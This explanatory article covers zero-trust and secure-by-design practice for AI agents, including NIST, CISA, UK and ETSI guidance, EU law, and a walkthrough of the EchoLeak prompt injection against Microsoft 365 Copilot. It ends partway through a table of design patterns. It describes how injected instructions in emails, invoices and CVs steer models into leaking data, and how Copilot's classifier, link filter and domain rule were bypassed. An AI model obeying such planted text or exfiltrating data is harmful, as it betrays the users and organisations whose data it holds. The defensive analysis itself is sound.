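# Secure-by-design practice and zero-trust architecture for AI systems in organisations

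## Secure by design, zero trust and what an AI system changes

Secure by design means building security into a product from the start and shipping it with safe defaults, so that the maker, not the customer, carries most of the burden. Under zero trust, the system checks each access request instead of trusting a user, device or program because of its place on the network. Both approaches predate the present generation of AI, but organisations now apply them to AI systems, especially AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools with little human direction at each step. An agent that pays bills, for example, needs some access to money. The two approaches affect how much access it should get, who decides that, and how far the damage can spread when something goes wrong.

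### From the guarded edge to zero trust

For decades, organisations usually protected their computers by guarding the edge of their networks. Firewalls separated the internal network from the internet, and people and machines inside could reach most of it. Security staff liked to compare a good network to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre.

John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, criticised that comparison in the report that introduced zero trust, *No More Chewy Centers* (2010). He pointed out that an intruder who gets through the shell can reach everything inside it, and that some thieves start on the inside. His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the big American credit bureaus, and so had their clients' passwords. Cummings sold credit reports to a criminal ring for $60 each. He left the job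 in 2000, but the thefts continued until 2002 because he had given his partners a laptop that fetched the reports automatically. The ring stole about 30,000 identities. Neither his employer nor the bureaus noticed. A customer, Ford's credit arm, discovered the thefts from its bills and from complaints. A stronger firewall would not have stopped Cummings, since he had real passwords.

Kindervag's remedy had three parts. Organisations would secure every connection to a resource, wherever it came from, and treat internal traffic as suspiciously as traffic from the internet. They would enforce least privilege, giving each user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. They would also inspect and log all traffic, because security staff, in his phrase, "trust a lot but verify very little". The last part was the hardest to follow at the time. According to ISC2's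 *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), organisations commonly kept only a fraction of their logs because they lacked storage and bandwidth, and they had poor tools for searching them.

The idea had forerunners. The US Department of Defense had published a strategy called "black core", which moved attention from the perimeter to the individual transaction, and from 2004 an industry group, the Jericho Forum, campaigned against relying on a single perimeter around a large network. But no large organisation had tried the idea until Google did. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) announced that the company was removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications onto the internet.

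A second paper, *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), describes how this worked. The system sorts devices into trust tiers according to their condition, such as whether the disk is encrypted or the latest security patches are installed. Each application has a minimum tier. Gateways in front of the applications send every request to a central access control engine, which allows or denies it. In the paper's example of a catering company, the delivery crew needs the address of a wedding but not the billing system. A laptop that misses a few minor patches drops a tier and loses access to some applications, while one that its owner reports stolen loses access to all of them.

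To run BeyondCorp, Google had to combine more than 15 sources of data about its devices, with about three million changes a day, and a typing error in the inventory could lock an employee out. As exceptions piled up, staff found it harder to learn why the system had denied them access. Still, by Google's account, most of its employees came to use BeyondCorp every day. Google has since gone further with Beyond Zero, which calls for a decision on every action.

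### The NIST model

Forrester's submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), proposed the three concepts as a basis for protecting vital industries. NIST's own treatment, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), remains the usual reference. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". The designer assumes that an attacker is already inside and aims to prevent lateral movement, the attacker's spread from the first compromised system to others.

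They set out seven tenets as an ideal goal, and accept that a given strategy may not put all of them fully into practice:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication needs securing, and a request from the office network meets the same requirements as one from a café.
3. Access lasts for one session and covers only what the task needs. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.
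4. A dynamic policy governs access, and takes in the identity of the requester, the state of the application and device, and often behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and programs, and takes none of them on trust.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and continue during it.
7. The organisation gathers as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve the policy.

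In the model behind the tenets, a requester, which may be a person or a program, reaches a resource through a policy enforcement point, which opens or blocks the connection. The enforcement point passes each request to a policy decision point. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which decides whether to grant access, and a policy administrator, which puts an approval into effect by issuing a credential for the session and telling the enforcement point to open the connection.

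The policy engine uses several signals to decide whether to allow a request. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practice guide, lists the main ones: the requester's identity and role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location, and whether the behaviour fits the user's habits. The engine can also use reports of current attacks. It logs every decision. If it allows the request, monitoring continues throughout the session, and the administrator can cut the connection before the session ends.

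The location of the enforcement point matters a good deal. Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport where passengers clear one checkpoint and are then trusted equally throughout the departure area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate.

### One invoice, two requests

An imaginary company uses an AI agent to process invoices. A clerk starts the agent on a £4,200 invoice from a packaging supplier. The agent has its own identity (an agent identity), separate from the clerk's, so that the company can authorise, trace and stop what it does. Company policy lets it read the files of suppliers with an open invoice and draft payments to them. Only a finance manager may approve a payment.

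The agent requests the supplier's file to compare the bank details. A few seconds later, it tries to approve the payment. The enforcement points in front of the supplier database and the payment system each hold the request they receive while the decision point evaluates the signals.

| Signal | Request to read the supplier file | Request to approve the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Valid agent identity; a clerk on duty started the task | Valid, on a fresh check |
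| Condition of the machine | Fully patched, approved software only | Unchanged, on a fresh check |
| Permissions | Reading files of suppliers with an open invoice | Drafting only; approval belongs to a finance manager |
| Sensitivity | Moderate | High: policy requires a person with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone |
| Past behaviour | One file, in line with a normal day | No earlier attempt to approve anything |
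| Decision | Allowed: this file, read-only, for five minutes | Refused, with an alert to the finance team |

For the first request, the policy administrator issues an access token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use a service without logging in again. This token opens one file and soon expires. The system would refuse if the agent tried to use it to change the bank details in the file or to read every supplier's files. The system checks the second request separately, regardless of the successful read, and refuses it. It logs both decisions, and the draft payment waits for a manager.

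How the engine combines the signals would matter here. Rose and colleagues distinguish a criteria-based method, in which a request must pass every test, from a score-based one, which adds up weighted signals and compares the total with a threshold. They see advantages in scoring, which adapts better to changing circumstances. But under scoring, a healthy machine and a valid identity could in principle make up for a missing permission to make a payment, so a fixed rule is better for blocking any power the agent should never have.

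They also distinguish methods that judge each request alone from those that consider recent history. Their example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A method that considers history can raise an alert when the count passes 100, but the other kind would not, because each request looks legitimate by itself.

Zero trust leaves some risks in place, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who steals that personnel officer's login and laptop can still read the employee database, because the officer has access to it. The decision point becomes a target, and if it breaks down, work stops. Zero trust does shrink the blast radius, which is the most damage that one compromised or faulty component could do.

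### Secure by design

All of this falls on the company that runs the agent, whereas secure by design puts the duty on whoever built it. The standard text is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first published in April 2023 and expanded that October, together with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries. It describes products as secure by design if their makers build them to protect reasonably well against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. Products that are secure by default are safe out of the box, at no extra charge. The guide compares this to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

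CISA and its partners address three principles to manufacturers:

1. "Take ownership of customer security outcomes". A maker should judge itself by whether its customers actually stay safe, and should remove whole classes of flaw instead of patching them one at a time.
2. "Embrace radical transparency and accountability". This includes publishing complete and accurate notices of vulnerabilities, even though a long list may look bad.
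3. "Build organizational structure and leadership to achieve these goals". Elsewhere the guide shortens this to "Lead from the Top": senior executives, and not only engineers, have to make security a priority.

Secure by design targets manufacturers' common practice of shipping a product with risky settings, then publishing a "hardening guide" that tells customers how to make it safe at their own expense. Millions of customers repeat work that the manufacturer could do once, and many lack the staff to do it properly. The agencies explicitly apply the three principles to AI systems, while allowing that particular practices may need to change.

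The guide is not binding, however, and the agencies concede that the work may raise development costs and that smaller firms may struggle. About 300 companies signed a CISA pledge to improve their products. In April 2025 the two officials who had helped lead the initiative resigned amid cuts at the agency, which left the initiative's future uncertain, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). CISA's new strategy, published on 26 October 2026, still includes plans for guidance on software security and supply-chain transparency, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.

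Secure by design makes the vendor responsible for building in security before a product ships, while zero trust covers how an organisation decides on access once the product is running. People often confuse the two. For the invoice agent, the vendor chooses whether the agent has its own identity, whether it starts read-only, and whether full logs cost extra. The customer writes the rule that only managers can approve payments. Even an excellent policy engine does little for the customer if the vendor's agent logs in under the clerk's name, because the engine can't then apply separate rules to the agent.

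### What an AI agent adds

An ordinary invoice program could go through the same two requests with the same result. Four features of AI agents make the problem harder.

A language model receives both instructions and data as text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. For example, the packaging supplier's invoice might include small print telling any software that reads it that the supplier has changed banks and that the file should be updated before payment. A clerk would treat this as a claim to verify, but a model may follow it as an order. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In the imaginary company, the file is safe only because the agent had read-only permission there. Every other check would have passed, since the identity was real and the machine was healthy.

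Prompt injection often leads to an older problem, the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a trusted program into using its own authority on the outsider's behalf. Suppose a supplier emails the agent and asks it to attach the prices that rival suppliers charge, "for reconciliation". The supplier has no right to see those prices, but the agent does, because it reads every supplier's invoices. If the agent also has a mailbox, it can send them, and the supplier gets them without breaking into anything. Rose and colleagues described this risk in 2020 without using the name. They warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker had no permission to perform, and added that such agents may face weaker login checks than people do.

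The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it act with the login of whoever started it, but this removes the protection in the invoice example. If a finance manager starts the agent, the system lets it approve the payment because the manager is entitled to. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, study this problem on shared scientific supercomputers, where an agent can reach every project that the researcher who launched it can access. Existing defences, they write, check "identity, but not intent", so an attacker who hijacks the agent does not need to break any access control.

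One fix is to let the agent do only what both it and the person it acts for have permission to do. The software company GitLab limits its own agents this way, according to its *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). Under that rule the manager's agent could not approve the payment, but it could still leak the rival prices, since its job includes both reading invoices and sending mail.

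Agents also vary from run to run. A conventional program follows the steps its author wrote, so a test is good evidence of how it will behave later. A language model usually picks each piece of its output partly at random, and an agent revises its plan as results come in, so the same invoice can lead to different sequences of actions. Fifty clean tests show that a bad action is uncommon, but not that it will never happen. This variation also makes it harder to define the normal behaviour that the personnel-office alert depends on.

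Finally, an agent can work too fast for that alert, which was designed for a person who opens a few dozen records a day and a colleague who has time to ask why the number went up. An agent can open hundreds of records before anyone reads the alert. Asking a person to approve every step gives up most of the benefit of using an agent, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them. It is better to save human approval for a few serious actions, such as payments, and have the system automatically refuse or halt the rest when they exceed a limit. Cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued recommendations for agents in May 2026.

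Some experts conclude that zero trust has to change. In ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?* (2026), Tom Vazdar, a professor of cybersecurity, says that "the original concept never anticipated" non-human users and that the field is moving from verifying identity to verifying intent. His point about non-human users is fair to Kindervag's report, which was mostly about people and packets, but less fair to the NIST model, which includes programs among its requesters and has a passage on AI and other software agents. No system can verify intent, because no component can observe it.

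A system can check an agent's behaviour, and Li and colleagues built one that does. Each agent on their cluster runs with a profile that lists the files and tools it may use for its task, the addresses it may contact and the amount of data it may send. Software on each machine records the agent's actions and reports them about once a second to a central service, which compares them with the profile. If an agent oversteps its profile, the system can slow it down, suspend it or shut it off. In their tests, the system detected all four kinds of attack they had implemented, typically within a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tried. However, the profiles alone caught 75 per cent of the attacks, and detecting the rest took an added layer that recognises known attack patterns. The researchers note that attackers can evade this layer by disguising the pattern. Nor would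 a profile of this kind catch an agent with permission to make small payments paying a forged invoice for a plausible sum from a supplier already on file.

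## The 2023 international guidelines and the UK code of practice

CISA and its partners had acknowledged that secure-by-design practices might need to change for AI, but had not worked out how. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made the first international attempt to do so on 27 November 2023, when it published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, written with CISA. Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, according to a notice from one signatory, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, titled *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023).

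In its announcement, *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC called the guidelines the first global ones on the subject. Chile, Nigeria, Israel and South Korea signed, but China and India did not, so "global" overstated their reach. The 17 companies and research bodies that contributed to the text included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which are among the firms the guidelines address.

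The guidelines apply to all machine learning, from spam filters to the models inside agents. They are mainly for providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. They cover four stages of a system's life.

### The four stages

At the design stage, providers should first decide whether the task needs AI. If it does, they should work out how someone might attack the system and what would happen to users or society if a component misbehaved. Choosing a model is also a security decision, and a small model may be better because people can work out why it produced an output. Providers should treat a model from elsewhere as untrusted code, because a model file can carry code that attacks the computer loading it. They should open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. If the system can act, for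 example by changing files, the provider should restrict what it can do, ship it with the safest settings and make users opt in to the riskier abilities.

During development, providers should hold suppliers of models and data to the standards they apply to other software, and have a substitute ready for anything critical. They should know where their models, prompts and logs are, record where the training data came from, and be able to restore a version they know to be good. The agencies expect a lot of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later, because AI products change quickly and the field has few settled conventions.

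At deployment, theft and tampering become the main concerns. An attacker can steal a model's files or reconstruct much of what the model does by sending it many queries, so the provider has to protect the query interface as well as the server. The provider should test a system before releasing it, including by attacking it (red teaming). It should also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge and, ideally, offer only the safest setting.

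Once the system is running, the provider should watch its outputs for sudden or gradual changes, log its inputs as far as privacy law allows, and deliver updates automatically by default. Changes to the data, the model or the prompt can alter how the system behaves, so the provider should test a major update as it would a new version. If the vendor moves the invoice agent to a newer model, the company should get a preview so it can check that the agent still only drafts payments.

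SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described the guidelines as "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated old security precepts. This criticism is fair for technical debt and most of the supply-chain advice, but less fair for the advice on model files, query interfaces and updates, where an organisation that treated its AI like any other software could easily miss the danger.

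### Provider and user

The guidelines start from a simple arrangement in which a provider builds, deploys and maintains the system, and a user supplies inputs and receives outputs. The agencies acknowledge that this arrangement is becoming uncommon. The vendor of the invoice agent, for example, probably rents a model from an AI laboratory and adds its own software, perhaps with a third firm's tool for reading scanned documents. The vendor is then both a provider to the company and a user of the laboratory's model.

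The agencies recommend that each provider take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users can rarely inspect what they have bought. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the product safely. Nobody can yet remove the risk of prompt injection, for example, so the laboratory should warn the vendor, and the vendor should warn the company.

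The company itself gets little attention, even though it decides which files and accounts the agent can use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for such organisations in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which expands on the last two stages of the guidelines. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the NSA's partners as CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to an NSA press release (2024), the intended readers are operators of national security systems and defence contractors that run AI somebody else designed. Rowe notes in *Deploying AI systems* that the advice applies to anyone bringing AI into a managed environment, and that it starts from the premise that models are software and may have ordinary flaws or even malicious code. The paper also recommends zero trust.

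A second NSA-led paper, *AI Data Security*, followed in May 2025. It covers the data used to train and run AI systems, including the risks of deliberate alteration and of drift, in which live data gradually stops resembling the training data. The agencies recommend digital signatures and records of where data came from. For the invoice agent, these measures would let the organisation tell who last changed a supplier's bank details.

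### A British code becomes a European standard

The British government wanted something firmer than guidance but short of law, so it proposed a voluntary code that it would then take to a standards body. Its consultation drew 123 responses, and 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Support for each of the 12 draft principles was between 83 and 90 per cent. Most responses came from organisations, including trade associations, and industry support for a voluntary scheme is not very surprising.

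The UK government published the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code has thirteen principles in five phases, the last of which, end of life, covers the disposal of data and models. On the same day, DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and later update it to match the resulting standard.

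ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* described as 13 principles broken into 72 trackable items. ETSI adopted the full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. Some wording from the UK code remains in the standard. According to its definition of end-users, for example, the category exists because "the voluntary Code" placed expectations on other parties.

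The standard uses five roles instead of provider and user. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators embed it in their own infrastructure. Data Custodians control permissions over the data. End-users include the clerk who starts the invoice agent, while Affected Entities may never use the system. The agent's vendor is a Developer, and the company that runs the agent is a System Operator and probably a Data Custodian.

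The UK code of practice settles much of what the 2023 guidelines left vague. Developers must test a system before release, and operators must test it again before use, with the developer's help. Developers must supply security updates where possible, and operators must pass them on. Both need a plan for incidents. The code also now requires warnings about risks that nobody can remove. For example, a vendor must tell the company using its system about prompt injection, and the company must tell its clerks.

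### How advice became a testable provision

The wording on reporting security flaws became stricter after the 2023 guidelines. Those guidelines describe a provider that will "maintain open lines of communication" for feedback on security, and that consents to researchers looking for vulnerabilities and reporting them. An assessor would find it hard to fail anyone against that description. Under provision 5.2.2-4 of the European standard, Developers and System Operators "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy", so an assessor can check whether the policy exists.

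ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and ban "must" except in quotations. The 2023 guidelines use neither "shall" nor "should" for most of their advice. They describe what a good provider does, in phrases such as "you apply", "you monitor" and "you document".

A testable provision may still miss what people care about, as CISA found in 2026. US federal agencies already had to publish disclosure policies. Yet when a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found internal CISA cloud keys in a public code repository, nine of his emails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it. Its reporting platform was meant for flaws affecting the wider community, not for its own.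 The agency admitted that its channels "were not well defined". In July it joined four allied agencies in advising suppliers to acknowledge reports within two or three business days and handle them separately from customer support.

Permissions matter more for agents and are harder to specify. In 2023 the agencies asked for "appropriate restrictions" on the actions an AI component can trigger. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 requires Developers and System Operators to grant an AI system permissions on other systems "only … as required for functionality", and to assess the risk. This is an improvement because an assessor can ask for the list of permissions and the risk assessment. But someone still has to decide what the functionality requires, so the invoice agent that could leak rival suppliers' prices would pass if the company wrote down that it needs both the invoices and the mailbox.

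Operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs. It also only recommends using independent security testers and designing systems to allow human oversight. Developers and operators must ensure that the system can withstand adversarial attacks, which no one can guarantee for a language model that reads untrusted text. The standard acknowledges elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies. It has no provision on giving an agent its own identity. The Five Eyes agencies covered agents separately in May 2026, and a group of agencies had covered industrial control systems in December 2025.

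ETSI's companion specification on how assessors should check conformity was still in development in January 2026, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### What binds, and from when

The law does not require organisations to follow any of the texts described so far. The "shall" provisions in EN 304 223 apply only to organisations that claim conformity or whose customers write the standard into a contract. National standards bodies had to adopt the standard by 30 September 2026, and Estonia and Slovenia did so months early, but adoption places no duty on companies. The Estonian entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. The binding rules come from two EU laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

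| Text | Status in December 2026 | Key date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines and NSA papers | Advice | None |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | None |
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | National adoption due by 30 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Binding now | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Law, but not yet applicable | 11 December 2027 |
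| AI Act, Article 15, for listed uses such as recruitment | Law, but not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for AI safety components in regulated products | Law, but not yet applicable | 2 August 2028 |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to computer programs, wherever the maker is based. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents carry the same first two deadlines. These duties extend to products already on the market, including ones the maker no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw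 Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). Makers don't have to search their old products for flaws, though, because the duty starts only when they learn of an exploited flaw or a severe incident.

The rest of the Act is the closest the law comes to requiring secure by design. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess risks, meet essential security requirements, handle vulnerabilities over the product's life and show that they comply before they can use the CE mark (Mondaq, *CRA Countdown*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An invoice agent that a customer installs is clearly a product. One that runs entirely as an online service is harder to classify, and the European Commission had to issue guidance on points including the treatment of remote data processing.

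Article 15 of the AI Act is narrower. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and names attacks such as data poisoning, the corruption of the data a model learns from. The invoice agent isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that ranked job applicants normally would be. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

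A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. In practice, manufacturers will probably meet many of the Article 15 security requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Take-up and results

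Take-up of the guidelines and the standard is hard to measure because neither requires organisations to disclose that they follow them. CISA's secure-by-design pledge offers better evidence because its signatories are public. Under the pledge, launched in May 2024, makers of business software promised to work towards seven goals over a year, including fewer default passwords, wider use of multi-factor authentication, and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. They were expected to show measurable progress, but they reported on themselves and faced no penalty for missing a goal.

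CISA's review of vulnerabilities in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, published in August 2026, found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals scanning the internet for known flaws in badly written software. "Stubborn weaknesses", types that have appeared on a list of the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019, account for 41.5 per cent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Three of the ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" under a standard from 2007. CISA blames organisational culture and poor adoption of secure by design.

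Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) criticises CISA for not addressing why years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered, or what to do about vendors who resist taking responsibility for their customers' security. The figures show no sign of the turnaround the pledge was meant to start, but they don't establish that it failed, because they don't separate signatories from other companies and much of the exploited software is older than the pledge. Removing a whole class of flaw can also mean rewriting a large program in another language, which takes years.

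Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who ran CISA's Secure by Design programme until they resigned in April 2025, launched their own software safety organisation in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, 2026). CISA still urges vendors to build security into their products, but the programme depended on a few committed officials, a weakness that a law would not have had to the same degree.

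The British code provides most of the case for voluntary schemes, which can get work on technical standards started while legislation is still being negotiated. The government published the code in January 2025, and ETSI had turned it into a European standard by December. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but its security rules for high-risk systems will not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest. The amending regulation attributes part of the delay to unfinished technical standards that the rules rely on.

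This does little to help a customer who wants to know today whether a vendor has kept its promises. A contract can do some of what the pledge could not, because a buyer can demand the disclosure policy, the list of permissions and the test results before paying. ETSI requires organisations to carry out due diligence on outside providers but only recommends that they make sure those providers follow the standard.

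## EchoLeak: an email that could instruct Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it to summarise the week's email or find the status of a project, Copilot searches the mail and files that the employee has permission to open, passes the relevant extracts to a language model and shows the model's answer. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could use this process to steal data by sending an employee a single email containing instructions for Copilot. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

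The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, the email's text could lead the model to include confidential details from internal files in its answer, in a form that the employee's software would send to the attacker.

Microsoft completed a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw entered the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-32711 the same day, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Customers had nothing to install, because the fix was on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that attackers had not reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. Outsiders can't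 easily check that, since Microsoft runs the service, but nobody has reported a victim.

Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, saw it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated on a dozen products.

### The safeguards that failed

Copilot had three defences against this kind of attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a rule limited the websites the program could contact. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past all three. The classifier missed instructions that resembled ordinary office correspondence, and the filter had a gap. The rule on websites trusted Microsoft's own services, and one of them provided a way round it. Zero trust was meant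 to end this practice of trusting a destination merely because of who owns it.

Accounts of the fix are second-hand. Reddy and Gujral, who worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts.

Microsoft (2025) described its general approach that July in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, without naming EchoLeak. The company uses both probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which lower the odds of a successful attack, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. It designs its products assuming that some injections will get through, so it also blocks known routes for sending data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta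 for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen similar flaws in products from ChatGPT to Slack and reports that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the routes attackers could use to send data out.

### Why zero-trust checks would have passed

Suppose a company had put a policy decision point in front of every file, and the finance director asks Copilot about next quarter's budget. Her login is valid, her laptop is fully patched, the company has approved Copilot, and she opens the budget every week. The decision point correctly allows the read, because she did ask the question. She is also entitled to read the attacker's email in her inbox, so the attacker never makes a request that the system could refuse.

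None of these signals shows who wrote the text the model is acting on. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim Labs researchers, who objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Copilot had become a confused deputy, letting the sender use the director's access. Least privilege would have limited the theft to what the director could open, but a finance director has access to a lot of data.

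The NIST model could include the missing signal, because its policy can take account of circumstances and software can record that a session has read text from outside the company. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* similarly advises designers to keep untrusted content from influencing the agent's planning. It also recommends short-lived privileges, but these would have done little against EchoLeak because the theft took place within one legitimate answer.

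### The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the weakness behind EchoLeak may never be fully removed. He wrote the article for security staff who assume that prompt injection is a new form of a problem they already know how to solve.

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a box on a website, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them, so the database never runs that text as a command.

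David C argues that a language model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts what comes next in a single stream of text. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden order to approve it. Developers can train the model to ignore such orders, mark the CV as data or try to detect attacks, but each method adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with this one they can only reduce the likelihood that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk should not use a language model for the job.

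The premise about models is accurate, but it only means that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour from the way it works. Models can still become much harder to fool, as they have since 2023. Experiments are better evidence for his pessimism. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks by adapting their own attacks to those defences.

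The comparison with SQL is the weaker part of David C's argument. Databases still run the commands they receive, and a program that pastes a visitor's text into a command is still vulnerable. Parameterised queries work because programmers changed how their software sends input to the database. The equivalent for an agent would be to fix the sequence of actions before any untrusted text arrives, and let that text supply only values. David C cites two papers that propose such designs. His conclusion therefore holds for the model, but only partly for a system built around it.

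One difference does count in his favour. A visitor to a website has no good reason to supply the command, but people do ask agents to act on instructions in documents. "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting" is an ordinary instruction, and nobody can specify in advance what the sender will ask for.

He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. It would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot would have lost access to internal files when it read an outsider's email. But it would also have stopped Copilot from comparing a customer's email with the company's copy of the contract, which is the kind of work people buy it for.

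### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A less strict rule is that no system should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. Willison calls this combination "the lethal trifecta". Copilot had all three, as does the invoice agent that reads every supplier's invoices and has a mailbox. Taking away the agent's mailbox would prevent the leak of rival prices. Restricting the mailbox to known suppliers' addresses would still allow the leak, because the thief in that example is a known supplier.

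The channel through which data leaves can be hard to spot. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but displaying its answer would have leaked the data. Microsoft notes that an agent could leak a single bit of information by calling a tool or not, if the attacker can see the effect. Willison's rule also deals only with theft, so an agent with no outgoing channel could still delete files or change a supplier's bank details. Vendors can't enforce the rule for customers who connect tools from several sources, each harmless alone. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect 95 per cent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

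### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the broader principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any harmful action, including a leak. The researchers, from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models. They propose six designs for more limited agents that can come closer to it.

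| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Refuses requests that the designers did not foresee |
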